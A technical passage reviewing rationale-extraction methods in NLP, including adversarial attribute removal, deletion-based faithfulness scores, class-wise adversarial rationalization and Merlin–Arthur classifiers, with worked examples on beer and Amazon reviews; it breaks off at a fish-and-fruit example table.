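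Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how misleading a training adversary can be in a related game. An encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier predicted the tweet's sentiment from the list. An adversary was trained to predict the author's race from the same list, while the encoder was trained to make it fail. The race labels were estimates based on the author's location and wording. Half the tweets came from each of the two racial groups, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

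After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, about the level of chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets the encoder had not trained on. In three other combinations of task and attribute, the adversary's accuracy was also near 50%, while new classifiers reached 57.3% to 63.1%.

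The adversary reduced the leak somewhat. A new classifier scored higher, at 64.5%, when the encoder trained without an adversary. Larger adversaries, heavier weights and several adversaries at once reduced the leak further, but none removed it.

Newer work on removing attributes from neural representations has found the same weakness. Adversarial scrubbing fine-tunes a language model against an adversary, but *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that a suitable nonlinear classifier can still partly recover protected attributes afterward.

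He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study LEACE, which uses a formula instead of an adversary to remove an attribute from image representations. The formula guarantees that a linear classifier fitted to the same data afterwards will score exactly at chance, so that score doesn't show whether the attribute can be detected in new data or by other kinds of classifier. They also found that the attribute often remained detectable among images with the same task label, even though LEACE had removed the overall linear association.

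These studies concern lists of numbers, which an encoder can rearrange freely. A selector can only keep or remove each word, so it has fewer ways to disguise information, and the error may be smaller in selection games. No result in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* shows how large that error is.

### Testing with fresh predictors

The remedy is to evaluate every model as Elazar and Goldberg evaluated their encoder:

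1. Freeze the trained selector and discard the complement predictor from the game.
2. Run the selector as it would run in use, without sampling, and save the complements.
3. Train new complement predictors on them from scratch, with several sizes and architectures.
4. Choose the best one on development texts and report its accuracy on test texts.

New predictors of several sizes are necessary because a small network may miss evidence that a larger one can use. Training them on texts that the selector has not trained on also helps, since its selections there may be less thorough.

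Interpreting the result requires several comparisons. A predictor that receives only blanks gives the baseline accuracy, and one that receives the full text shows how much evidence is available. Random masks with the same number of words and pieces show how much evidence any deletion of that size would remove. Yu and colleagues already report all three for their beer and relation tasks, so only the fresh predictors for the three-player models are missing. A predictor that receives the mask without any words would show how much of the accuracy could come from the pattern of blanks.

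The test can only show that a rationale is not comprehensive. Comprehensiveness requires H(Y|Rᶜ) to be at least H(Y|R) + h, but a predictor's average loss on the complement gives only an upper bound on H(Y|Rᶜ). Suppose h is 0.3 bits and a fresh predictor has an expected loss of 0.2 bits on new texts. H(Y|Rᶜ) is then at most 0.2 bits. Since H(Y|R) cannot be negative, the required minimum is at least 0.3 bits, so the rationale is not comprehensive. If the loss is 0.9 bits instead, the complement may contain little information about Y, or a better predictor may exist. Trying more predictors makes the second explanation less likely but cannot rule it out.

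### The deletion-based score

Many papers use a cheaper measure that is also called comprehensiveness. It comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with rationales marked by people. Let m be a trained model, j the class it predicts for the full text, and m(X)ⱼ the probability it gives that class. The score is the drop in this probability when the rationale is deleted:

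score = m(X)ⱼ − m(Rᶜ)ⱼ

If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the score is 0.35, and higher scores are better. For methods that weight every word instead of selecting some, DeYoung and colleagues delete the highest-weighted 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the drops in probability.

The score uses the same model m throughout, without retraining, so it measures how much m depends on the selected words. A fresh predictor trained on the complements measures how much information about the label remains for any model to learn. Suppose a comment contains "moron" and "jerk", and m has learned to react only to "moron". Deleting "moron" gives a high score, but a fresh predictor would learn from such complements that "jerk" also signals an attack, which shows that the rationale is incomplete.

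Deletion itself may also change a fixed model's output. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that average 16 words, deleting randomly ranked words gave a score of 0.081. Ranking the words by attention weights, a common measure of importance, gave an only slightly higher score of 0.105. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for random words.

DeYoung and colleagues did not compute this score for models that select words outright, which they regard as faithful by construction. Applying it to the predictor from a selection game would be a mistake, because that predictor has trained only on rationales. As in interlocking, it may have low confidence on a complement that contains excellent evidence, because it has never trained on evidence of that kind. The drop in confidence then gives the rationale a good score even though the rationale left that evidence out.

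The first-word, last-word code is an extreme case. For a review with label 0, the rationale is the first word, so the complement lacks that word but still has the last one. Given this complement, the predictor may well switch to label 1, and the probability of label 0 would fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0. If the drop is measured from the prediction on the rationale, the rationale gets an almost perfect score even though it contains no evidence. A newly trained complement predictor would expose the code because it would be as accurate as a full-text classifier.

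Using a separate full-text classifier as m avoids this problem, but the score then describes that classifier's behaviour. It also leaves open which score to trust when several disagree. DeYoung and colleagues pair comprehensiveness with a sufficiency score, the drop in probability when only the rationale is kept, where lower is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two can rank the same rationales in opposite orders. In their example, rescaled to probabilities, a model gives its predicted class a probability of 1 on the full input:

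| Rationale | Probability from rationale alone | Probability without rationale | Sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The first rationale scores better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither score is correct in general, because a rationale can be read as a claim that its words are enough for the prediction or as a claim that the prediction depends on them. The right test depends on which claim the user needs. Their framework covers only tests of a fixed model, but the argument extends naturally to retraining. A moderator who wants every attack highlighted needs to know whether any evidence remains in the rest of the comment, and only the fresh-predictor test addresses that.

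### The three-player model as a later baseline

Later papers have compared the three-player model with their own methods, which provides a check on the original results. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) compares the three-player model with the two-player model at matched lengths. Every selector had to choose one continuous stretch of 10, 20 or 30 words from a beer review. The table gives F1 against the human-marked sentences.

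| Aspect and model | 10 words | 20 words | 30 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, two-player | 8.07 | 12.31 | 29.29 |
| Appearance, three-player | 9.50 | 14.47 | 14.03 |
| Aroma, two-player | 20.30 | 34.25 | 48.02 |
| Aroma, three-player | 32.57 | 35.81 | 39.67 |
| Palate, two-player | 21.40 | 21.60 | 24.47 |
| Palate, three-player | 10.65 | 22.63 | 28.18 |

The three-player model has a higher F1 in six of the nine comparisons, but its average F1 is slightly lower (23.1 against 24.4). Its accuracy on the development set is higher in eight of the nine, so the text it selected predicted the label better, but it was no better at finding the right text overall.

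This is probably because *Invariant Rationalization* deliberately uses reviews in which the ratings for different aspects are highly correlated, and complement control does not favor a remark about taste over an equally predictive one about appearance. A rationale limited to a single stretch of text also cannot combine evidence from several places. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the three-player model was trained with policy gradient and the two-player model with a straight-through estimator. *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (2021) reports nearly the same baseline figures, but it copied them from *Invariant Rationalization*, so they are not a second test.

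Another experiment in *Invariant Rationalization* adds commas and full stops to film reviews so that they predict the label in training but not in testing. The two-player model selected the added punctuation in 78.24% of test reviews. The paper does not test the three-player model here, on the grounds that it would obviously fail, since any added punctuation left in the complement could be used to predict the label. This reasoning follows directly from the model's objective.

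*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* reports a more favourable result on film reviews and little benefit on beer:

| Task | Two-player F1 | Three-player F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 72.8 | 68.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| Beer, palate | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| Film reviews | 24.1 | 28.0 |

On the beer reviews, the models selected a single sentence, and one sentence usually contains all the marked evidence. Once a selector has found it, a third player has little to add. On the film reviews, the models could select separate words, with a penalty for exceeding 20% of the text or ten pieces. These reviews contain many marked phrases, several of which are enough to predict the label by themselves. Complement control should help with this kind of redundancy, and recall did rise, but only from 21.1% to 26.0%.

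Some of the weak baseline results may reflect training difficulties rather than the objective. *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) ran the three-player model with and without introspection and found both versions unstable, which it attributes to policy gradient. The comparisons in *Invariant Rationalization* and *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* judge rationales by human annotations and do not report complement accuracy, so they don't show how well a newly trained predictor could predict the label from the text the three-player model left out.

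## Class-wise adversarial rationalization

The games described so far produce one rationale per text. A product review often contains both praise and complaints, so a single rationale either mixes the two or omits one. Chang and colleagues therefore define a separate rationale for every class. A review gets one rationale with evidence for "positive" and another with evidence for "negative", whichever label is correct. They call the rationale for the correct class factual and a rationale for any other class counterfactual. Their game replaces the complement predictor with a rival selector, which tries to produce the same rationales from texts of the wrong class.

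### Two selectors and a discriminator

The game for the class "positive" has three players:

- The factual selector works only on positive reviews and selects a rationale for "positive".
- The counterfactual selector works only on negative reviews and also selects a rationale for "positive".
- The discriminator receives one of these rationales and outputs d, the probability that it came from the factual selector.

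The "negative" class has its own three players, with the two kinds of review swapped, so a two-class task has six players.

Write R_f for a factual selector's rationale and R_c for a counterfactual selector's. The discriminator for "positive" trains on cross-entropy, minimizing

−P(positive) · E[ln d(R_f)] − P(negative) · E[ln(1 − d(R_c))]

where the first average runs over positive reviews and the second over negative ones. The selectors each maximize a payoff that rises with d:

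factual selector: E[h_f(d(R_f))] over positive reviews

counterfactual selector: E[h_c(d(R_c))] over negative reviews

Both selectors must choose short rationales made of few pieces. The functions h_f and h_c can take several forms. With h_f(x) = ln x and h_c(x) = −ln(1 − x), the game resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to tell them from real examples. The factual selector then lowers the discriminator's loss and the counterfactual selector raises it. In their experiments, Chang and colleagues use h(x) = x for both functions.

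The factual selector receives only positive reviews and the counterfactual selector only negative ones, so when the discriminator predicts which selector produced a rationale, it is in effect predicting the label. Unlike the predictor in the two-player game, it gets half of its training data from a selector trained to mislead it.

The selectors read the whole review to choose text from it, but no player receives the complement (the unselected text) on its own, and no term in the objectives depends on it.

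### Why a punctuation code does not pay

Suppose half the reviews are positive. The word "excellent" occurs in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, and every review contains a full stop.

For any rationale r, the best possible discriminator compares how often each selector sends it. With balanced classes,

d(r) = p_f(r) / (p_f(r) + p_c(r))

where p_f(r) is the share of positive reviews for which the factual selector sends r, and p_c(r) is the share of negative reviews for which the counterfactual selector does.

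If the factual selector always picks a full stop, the counterfactual selector can do the same, because negative reviews have full stops too. The discriminator's best output is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Picking the full stop in only some positive reviews doesn't help, because the counterfactual selector can match any frequency.

"Excellent" is different because the rival can send it only when a negative review contains it. If the factual selector shows the word whenever it occurs and otherwise shows nothing, its rival can match it only up to 5%. The output for "excellent" is then 0.40/0.45 = 0.89. An empty rationale comes from the other 60% of positive reviews and 95% of negative ones, so its output is 0.60/1.55 = 0.39. With linear payoffs, the factual selector's average is

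0.40 · 0.89 + 0.60 · 0.39 = 0.59

compared with 0.50 for the full stop. The counterfactual selector's average is 0.41. In this setting the two averages always add up to 1, so each selector's gain is the other's loss.

A punctuation code works in the two-player game because no other player sends full stops from negative reviews, but here the rival does. The same applies to the first-word, last-word code, since reviews of both classes have a first word. Chang and colleagues therefore conclude that their game does not suffer from degeneration.

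Separate selectors alone would not prevent degeneration. If the two classes had separate selectors that both cooperated with a single predictor, each selector could mark its rationales with its own symbol. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, suggested this simpler design as a baseline and was not convinced that it must degenerate. The published experiments do not include it.

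### The theorem

Chang and colleagues prove their result for a simplified kind of text, described only by which words of a vocabulary it contains. They assume that:

- There are two classes.
- Given the class, each word occurs independently of the others.
- The selectors decide on each word independently of the others.
- The discriminator is ideal.

For word i, let Pᵢ be the share of positive reviews that contain it and Qᵢ the share of negative reviews that do. Let pᵢ be the share of positive reviews in which the factual selector shows the word, and qᵢ the share of negative reviews in which the counterfactual selector shows it. A selector can only show words that the review contains, so pᵢ ≤ Pᵢ and qᵢ ≤ Qᵢ.

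The first part of the theorem gives the counterfactual selector's best response to any factual selector:

qᵢ = min(pᵢ, Qᵢ)

The counterfactual selector matches the factual selector's frequency for each word, up to the word's frequency in negative reviews. For "excellent" this gives min(0.40, 0.05) = 0.05, and for the full stop it gives the factual selector's own frequency.

The second part gives the factual selector's best choice against this response, when its rationales may contain at most α words on average (Σ pᵢ ≤ α). It picks a set I of words, shows them whenever they occur, and never shows any others. Every word in the set must be commoner in positive reviews than in negative ones (Pᵢ > Qᵢ). Among the sets that fit the limit, the best one maximizes

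E[h(P(X_I | positive) / P(X_I))] over positive reviews

where X_I records which words of the set occur in a review. If h is the logarithm, this is the part of the mutual information between the words and the label that belongs to the class "positive". Chang and colleagues call it class-wise mutual information. With the linear payoff it measures the same kind of difference on another scale, the chi-squared divergence.

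The table shows why always or never showing a good word gives a higher payoff than showing it only sometimes. It uses the linear payoff and the "excellent" example, with an empty rationale in all other reviews.

| Share of positive reviews in which the selector shows "excellent" | Discriminator's output for "excellent" | Factual selector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.505 |
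| 20% | 0.80 | 0.526 |
| 40% | 0.89 | 0.588 |

Up to 5%, the rival matches every use, so the selector gains nothing. Beyond that, the payoff rises at an increasing rate, so splitting a limited number of words evenly between two equally good candidates is worse than using them all on one. In the optimal solution, at most one word appears only part of the time, to use up what remains of the limit.

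The second part needs two further assumptions. The limit must be too tight to include every word that is more common in the class, and the payoff must be jointly convex in the frequencies pᵢ. The linear payoff does not always satisfy the convexity condition, although Chang and colleagues write that both it and the logarithmic payoff do. Suppose two words both occur in every positive review and in no negative one. The linear payoff is 0.5 if the selector never shows either word, 0.8 if it shows each independently half of the time, and 1 if it always shows both. If the payoff were convex, the middle value could be at most 0.75, the average of the other two. The proof needs convexity only when the selector trades one word for another at a fixed total length. That condition holds in this example, because always showing just one of the words gives 1, which is higher than the 0.8 from showing each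 half of the time.

The independence assumption is a larger gap between the theorem and real reviews, where words such as "huge" and "head" tend to occur together. Wäldchen and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for most datasets, including the ones in these experiments, and their own guarantees do not require it. They also note that the theorem is not quantitative, so it does not show how informative the rationales are when the players do not reach the optimum.

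### What the optimum leaves in the complement

A supporting lemma in the same paper describes the optimum when rationales have no length limit. The factual selector includes every occurrence of every word that is more common in its class. It may include or omit any other word, because the rival selector can match those words and they do not affect the payoff. An unlimited rationale may therefore contain all the evidence for the class along with any number of tokens that carry no evidence, such as full stops.

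With a limit on the average number of words shown, the optimum contains only the most informative set of words that fits. Suppose "superb" occurs in 30% of positive reviews and 4% of negative ones. Showing both "excellent" and "superb" raises the payoff from 0.588 to 0.638, but needs 0.7 words per review on average. If the limit is 0.4, the best choice is "excellent" alone. "Superb" then remains in the complement, where a complement predictor could use it. In the game of Yu and colleagues, the selector would incur a penalty for this if the margin were not met. In the class-wise game, the selector loses only the payoff that "superb" would have added, which it cannot gain within the limit.

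Even the unlimited result depends on selecting word by word. Return to comment moderation and suppose that "moron" and "jerk" each occur in half of all attacks, independently, and never in harmless comments. Attacks and harmless comments are equally common. A selector that must decide on each word separately gets 0.80 for showing both insults wherever they occur and 0.67 for showing only "moron", so it shows both. But a selector that reads the whole comment can show one insult when both are present:

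| Selection | Average payoff | Words per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Only "moron", wherever it occurs | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Every insult | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| One insult per attack that has any | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The last two rows have the same payoff because one insult is enough for the discriminator to be certain. Any pressure to be brief then favours leaving out the second insult. The selectors in the experiments read the whole text, as Wäldchen and colleagues point out, so the theorem's restriction does not apply to them. The class-wise game has the same weakness as the two-player game when evidence is redundant.

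A test for evidence that these rationales leave out is fairer if it deletes the rationales for both classes from each review. If an evaluator deletes only the factual rationale, "excellent" disappears from the positive reviews but stays in the 5% of negative reviews that contain it. A new predictor trained on these complements would learn that "excellent" always indicates a negative review. The complement would then predict the label partly because the selector had correctly picked "excellent" as evidence for the positive class. At the unlimited optimum, deleting both rationales removes every word that is more common in one class than in the other, and under the theorem's assumptions the remaining words carry no information about the label. The blanks could still reveal something about it, as they do in the game of Carton and colleagues.

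### From six players to three networks

At the optimum, both selectors for a class select the same informative words. Chang and colleagues use this to justify sharing parameters, which reduces the six players to three networks. They train one selector network per class and give it the review's correct label as an extra input, which switches it between factual and counterfactual mode. A single discriminator serves both classes and receives the class in question as an extra input.

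Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that this reduces the three-player game to a game between a generator and a discriminator, and wished the paper had made that explicit. Chang and colleagues maintain in the paper that the two modes are still distinct players because they train on different objectives. With linear payoffs, however, both modes train to raise the discriminator's output. They differ in the reviews they work on and in the response of the discriminator, which trains to give high outputs for one mode's rationales and low outputs for the other's.

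All three networks are bidirectional LSTMs. Training uses a straight-through gradient in place of the noisy policy-gradient estimates of the earlier three-player games. The length and continuity limits become penalties:

λ₁ · |average share of words selected − α| + λ₂ · average number of switches

Here α is a target share of the text, such as 10%. Unlike the hinge in Yu and colleagues' game, the length term also penalizes rationales whose average length is below the target. This encourages the selector to add other words when it runs out of evidence.

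Training alternates between the classes. One step passes a batch of reviews with both labels through the selector for class 0, then uses the resulting rationales to update that selector and the discriminator. The next step does the same for class 1.

The correct label for a new review is unknown, so the model cannot use it to choose a mode. Chang and colleagues always use the factual mode, for both classes, because its training data contain more of the words it should select. But the factual mode for "positive" is trained only on positive reviews, and it must now find praise in negative ones too. How well it does this depends on whether the two modes have learned the same rule, as they would at the optimum. When a label is available, such as the output of another classifier that needs explaining, the model can use it to choose the mode.

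The training objectives extend easily to more than two classes. Each class t has a factual selector that works on texts of class t, a counterfactual selector that works on all other texts, and a discriminator. Chang and colleagues leave a theorem for this version to future work.

The model explains labels and does not predict them. *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* builds on the same game, and *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* lists no accuracy for either model because both use the label when selecting text. Chang and colleagues stress that their selectors do not receive the correct label during evaluation. But the model produces two rationales for each review, and an evaluator needs the label to know which one is factual. In the two-player model, the selector has to find evidence for the right class without the label.

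### Agreement with human annotations

The first experiment uses Amazon reviews of books and electronics. To get reviews with mixed opinions, Chang and colleagues trained on those with two or four stars. For testing, they used reviews that listed "pros:" and "cons:", and treated the first 100 tokens after each heading as the marked evidence for that class. The resulting test set had 100 annotated book reviews and 312 annotated electronics reviews.

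They compared their model with the two-player game and with a post-hoc method. The post-hoc method trains a classifier on full texts, freezes it, and then trains one selector per class to raise the classifier's score for that class. The table shows the factual rationales, with about 20% of the words selected.

| Model | Books, precision | Books, recall | Books, F1 | Electronics, precision | Electronics, recall | Electronics, F1 |
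|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player | 55.1 | 20.1 | 29.5 | 49.7 | 22.8 | 31.3 |
| Post-hoc | 64.5 | 28.8 | 39.8 | 64.1 | 27.8 | 38.8 |
| Class-wise | 68.7 | 31.9 | 43.6 | 70.0 | 34.7 | 46.4 |

The F1 scores look low partly because the marked passages are long. The share of words selected times precision equals the share of words marked times recall, since both products give the share of words that are both selected and marked. For the class-wise model on books, this means about 45% of the text is marked, so a rationale with 21% of the words can reach a recall of at most about 46%. A random selection would have a precision of about 45%, so the two-player model, which cannot separate praise from complaints, is not far above chance. As expected, class-wise rationales help most on this kind of text.

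The post-hoc method, which has no adversary, also improves considerably on the two-player model. Much of the gain may therefore come from having a selector for each class, and the rest, about 4 points on books and 8 on electronics, from the game.

For counterfactual rationales, the class-wise model has higher precision than the post-hoc method (72.2% against 70.2% on books, 76.4% against 72.6% on electronics). The post-hoc method has higher F1 (47.4 against 31.5 on books, 30.7 against 23.1 on electronics), but it also selects more text (27.9% of the words against 15.2% on books). Chang and colleagues matched the models only on the length of the factual rationales.

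The annotations of the beer and hotel reviews mark evidence about one aspect at a time. With about 10% of the words selected, the F1 scores for factual rationales are:

| Model | Beer, appearance | Beer, aroma | Beer, palate | Hotel, location | Hotel, service | Hotel, cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player | 56.2 | 57.3 | 47.5 | 48.6 | 39.1 | 33.0 |
| Post-hoc | 50.4 | 39.8 | 29.4 | 31.1 | 30.3 | 23.3 |
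| Class-wise | 59.9 | 40.1 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 41.1 | 33.9 |

The class-wise model leads in five of six cases, by 1 to 4 points. These leads are small, especially since Chang and colleagues tried several settings for each model and reported the best score on the annotated reviews themselves. The selector for "negative" also hardly affects the beer scores, because 923 of the 936 reviews annotated for appearance are positive, and the proportions for aroma and palate are similar.

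The class-wise model is 17 points behind on aroma. Chang and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the marked passages about aroma often contain both praise and criticism. A class-wise rationale should include only one of these, which lowers its recall even when everything it selects is correct. Second, after selecting the relevant evidence, the model must still reach the target length, so it adds words with the right sentiment about other aspects.

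The mixed passages can explain why recall fell from 48.3% to 33.3%, but not why precision fell from 70.5% to 50.3%. The second reason can explain the drop in precision, and the tests with human readers support it. From the class-wise rationales for aroma, people guessed the sentiment correctly 81% of the time but the aspect only 48% of the time. They identified the aspect 72% of the time for appearance and 75% for palate.

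Later results suggest that neither reason sets a firm limit. *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* keeps the class-wise selectors and adds losses that pull the classifier's internal features and outputs on the rationale towards those for the full text. At about the same rationale length, F1 on aroma rises from 40.1 to 54.3 and precision from 50.3% to 63.1%. F1 also improves to 64.7 on appearance and 51.7 on palate. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) then reached 63.2 on appearance, 68.2 on aroma and 61.8 on palate with a two-player model whose selector and predictor share an encoder, so good agreement with human annotations does not require a rival selector. More recently, Brinner and Zarrieß kept the class-wise idea without separate players, using a single model that outputs a mask for every class.

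### What readers concluded from the rationales

Chang and colleagues also showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 100 reviews from each dataset, with every word outside the rationale blocked out. For the Amazon reviews, workers guessed whether the review was positive or negative. A factual rationale succeeds if the worker guesses the correct label, while a counterfactual one succeeds if the worker guesses the wrong one.

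| Model | Factual, books | Factual, electronics | Counterfactual, books | Counterfactual, electronics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player | 81% | 79% | – | – |
| Post-hoc | 84% | 80% | 59% | 57% |
| Class-wise | 91% | 88% | 68% | 63% |

The class-wise model is best throughout, but each figure is based on 100 reviews and has a standard error of 3 to 5 points. Its 7-point lead over the post-hoc method on books could easily be due to chance, although its lead in every comparison makes that less likely. A NeurIPS reviewer made a similar complaint and asked how much the workers agreed with each other.

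For beer and hotels, workers had to guess both the sentiment and the aspect, so random guesses succeed one time in six. With factual rationales, the class-wise model again did best in five of six cases, with success rates from 52% to 78%. The exception was again aroma, where its success rate was 42%, compared with 57% for the two-player model.

Its counterfactual rationales worked less well. They led workers to both the intended aspect and the wrong sentiment in 41% of cases for beer appearance and 43% for palate, but only 13% for aroma. The paper's bar chart shows higher figures for beer (58%, 51% and 17%), which match the rates for guessing the aspect alone. Workers chose both the intended aspect and the wrong sentiment in 8% of cases for hotel cleanliness, which is below chance. Chang and colleagues explain that remarks on cleanliness are usually short and one-sided, so there is little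 contrary evidence to find. This fits the workers' separate answers, in which they picked the wrong sentiment 62% of the time but the intended aspect only 13%, so the selected words must have come mostly from remarks about something else.

One of the paper's illustrations has the same fault. In a review that is positive about a beer's appearance, the model selects "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as factual evidence. For the counterfactual rationale, it selects "really light body like water", a complaint from the part of the review about how the beer feels in the mouth.

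### Cutting out a negation

A counterfactual rationale can also be misleading, which is worse than being off topic. The instructions to the workers warn that words may be blocked to trick them, and give the example "This is not bad". With "not" blocked, the worker sees "This is ■ bad". The selected word "bad" suggests the negative class, but the full text offers no evidence for that class.

The game rewards selecting a word without its negation. The counterfactual selector for "negative" works on positive reviews, and selecting "bad" raises the discriminator's output even if the review said "not bad". The theorem does not distinguish negated words from others either, because it represents a text only by which words occur in it. The 5% of negative reviews that contain "excellent" may include some that praise the label on the bottle and some that call the beer "far from excellent".

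A selector that found real drawbacks and one that left out negations could get the same score in the human test, which counts a counterfactual rationale as a success whenever the reader picks the wrong label. The annotated Amazon reviews give better evidence, because there the selected words count as correct only if they come from the section that lists points for the class. By the same calculation as before, about 55% of the text is marked for the counterfactual class, so the precision of 72% to 76% is clearly better than chance. However, a word from the right section may still have lost its negation.

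The discriminator does provide some protection. Suppose "bad" occurs in 30% of negative reviews and in 20% of positive ones, mostly as "not bad". If both selectors show it whenever they can, the discriminator's output for "bad" is only 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. The factual selector can raise this output by showing more of the context. From "the taste was bad" it can select "was bad", while from "the taste was not bad" the counterfactual selector can produce only "was ■ bad", with a gap. If the adjacent words "was bad" occur in 25% of negative reviews and 2% of positive ones, the discriminator's output for them is 0.25/0.27 = 0.93. A discriminator that detects the gap can therefore push the factual selector towards phrases that are hard to imitate. The counterfactual selector will still cut negations when it has no better option, because a weak imitation scores higher than none.

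To get an honest list of pros and cons from the two rationales, a reader needs the evidence for each class to mean the same thing in the rationale as it did in the review. The counterfactual selector is instead trained to produce rationales that are mistaken for factual ones. Always using the factual mode only partly removes that incentive, because the two modes share a network. The factual mode for "negative" has also trained only on negative reviews, so it has had little chance to learn not to select "bad" when it follows "not".

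### A rival selector as an attacker

Liu and colleagues use a rival selector more narrowly. They keep the two-player game and its single rationale, but add an attacker that selects text from each review to make the predictor output the wrong label. They train the predictor to give the correct label for the normal rationale and a 50/50 prediction for the attacker's selection. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can expose this by selecting full stops from negative reviews.

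Reviews with mixed opinions seem to cause a problem, because the attacker can also select real praise from a negative review, and the predictor then trains to ignore it. Liu and colleagues prove that this does limited harm. As long as a piece of evidence is at least as common in its own class as in the other, the predictor's confidence in it stays at 0.75 or higher. For the earlier example, in which "excellent" occurs in 40% of positive and 5% of negative reviews, the predictor's best output is

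(0.40 · 1 + 0.05 · 0.5) / 0.45 = 0.94

By the same formula, the attack deters codes less than the class-wise game does. If the selector sends a full stop from every positive review and the attacker sends one from every negative review, the predictor's best output for "positive" is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, whereas the discriminator in the class-wise game would output 0.5. Under the attack, a code therefore still predicts the label better than guessing, though with less confidence than strong evidence does.

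The method worked better than this calculation suggests. Against an ordinary two-player model, the attacker changed the predicted label most of the time. After training with the 50/50 target, the attacker succeeded in about half of cases, which suggests that the predictor no longer relied on a pattern the attacker could copy. With 10% of the words selected, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 on beer appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 on aroma, from 58.7 to 62.0 on palate and from 33.5 to 47.1 on hotel service. Each text result comes from a single random seed, but F1 improved in all twelve comparisons with the plain two-player model. Like the class-wise game, this method has no player that receives the complement, so it discourages codes but does not penalize a selector for omitting real evidence.

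## Guarantees from an adversarial selector: Merlin–Arthur classifiers

Wäldchen and colleagues also use a selector that selects evidence for the wrong class. Unlike the class-wise theorem, their theory gives a lower bound on how informative the selected part of an input is, even when the players are not ideal. The bound depends on two error rates that an evaluator can measure on test data and on two constants that are much harder to determine.

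### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

The names Merlin and Arthur come from interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a verifier checks the claims of an untrusted prover. Merlin is a selector that picks part of the input to help the predictor, Arthur, name the correct class. Morgana is a second selector that picks part of the same input to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur receives one selection at a time, without being told which selector chose it, and can answer "don't know".

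Suppose sea and sky are equally common in pictures of boats and pictures of islands. Without Morgana, Merlin can show the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, and Arthur can classify perfectly from this code. Morgana can make Arthur mistake a boat for an island by showing him the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur does best to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to show the boat or the island itself.

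Arthur's loss has one part for each selector:

L_Merlin = −ln p(correct class)

L_Morgana = −ln [p(correct class) + p(don't know)]

loss = (1 − γ) · L_Merlin + γ · L_Morgana

Abstaining costs nothing on Morgana's selections and a great deal on Merlin's. A higher γ makes Arthur more cautious.

Merlin replaces all the factual selectors in the class-wise game, Morgana replaces all the counterfactual selectors, and Arthur replaces the discriminators. Arthur's "Don't know" answer corresponds to every discriminator rejecting the evidence for its class. Merging the players lets one network learn from all the classes, and Arthur can use the fact that each input belongs to only one class.

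*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also merges the two selectors into a single prover. This prover argues for a randomly chosen class, so with ten classes it argues for the correct one only a tenth of the time. The paper's analysis also assumes that an error-free strategy exists, which is often false when selections must be small. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) applies such a game to solutions written by language models and likewise treats error-free play as impractical for neural networks.

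### Precision ignores the selector's choice

Completeness is the share of inputs for which Arthur predicts the correct class from Merlin's selection. Soundness is the share for which Morgana's selection fails to make Arthur predict the wrong class. The theory uses the corresponding error rates, ε_c and ε_s, each measured on the class where it is higher.

The quantity to bound is precision. If Merlin selects z from an input y, the precision of z is the probability that a random input containing z has the same class as y:

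precision(z) = P(class of x = class of y | x contains z)

Averaging over all inputs y gives Merlin's average precision. The definition counts every input that contains z, whether or not Merlin would have selected z there. This makes it stricter than H(Y|R), which can also be low because the selector's choice reveals the label. If a selector shows a full stop only in positive reviews, H(Y|R) can be 0. But negative reviews contain full stops too, so with balanced classes the precision is only 0.5.

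An average precision of p also implies that the selections carry, on average, at least H(Y) − H_b(p) bits of information about the class. Here, H_b(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy.

### The min-max theorem

With Merlin's strategy fixed, an input counts as a failure if Merlin cannot get the correct answer from Arthur or if Morgana can get the wrong one. The lowest failure rate that any Arthur can achieve against a perfect Morgana is ε_M. By the min-max theorem, one can remove a share ε_M of the inputs so that Merlin's selections have a precision of 1 on the rest.

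The proof first excludes every input on which the best Arthur fails. If Merlin's selection from a remaining boat picture also occurred in a remaining island picture, Morgana could send it from the island picture and fool Arthur, because he answers "boat" when he receives it. But then the island picture would already have been excluded as a failure, so the two remaining pictures cannot share that selection.

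The guarantee covers only the reduced set. The more useful claim, that precision is at least 1 − ε_M on all inputs, is false.

### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues show why with 14 pictures in two classes:

| Class | Six pictures | Seventh picture |
|---|---|---|
| A | One fish each, all different | All six fruits |
| B | One fruit each, all different | All six fish |
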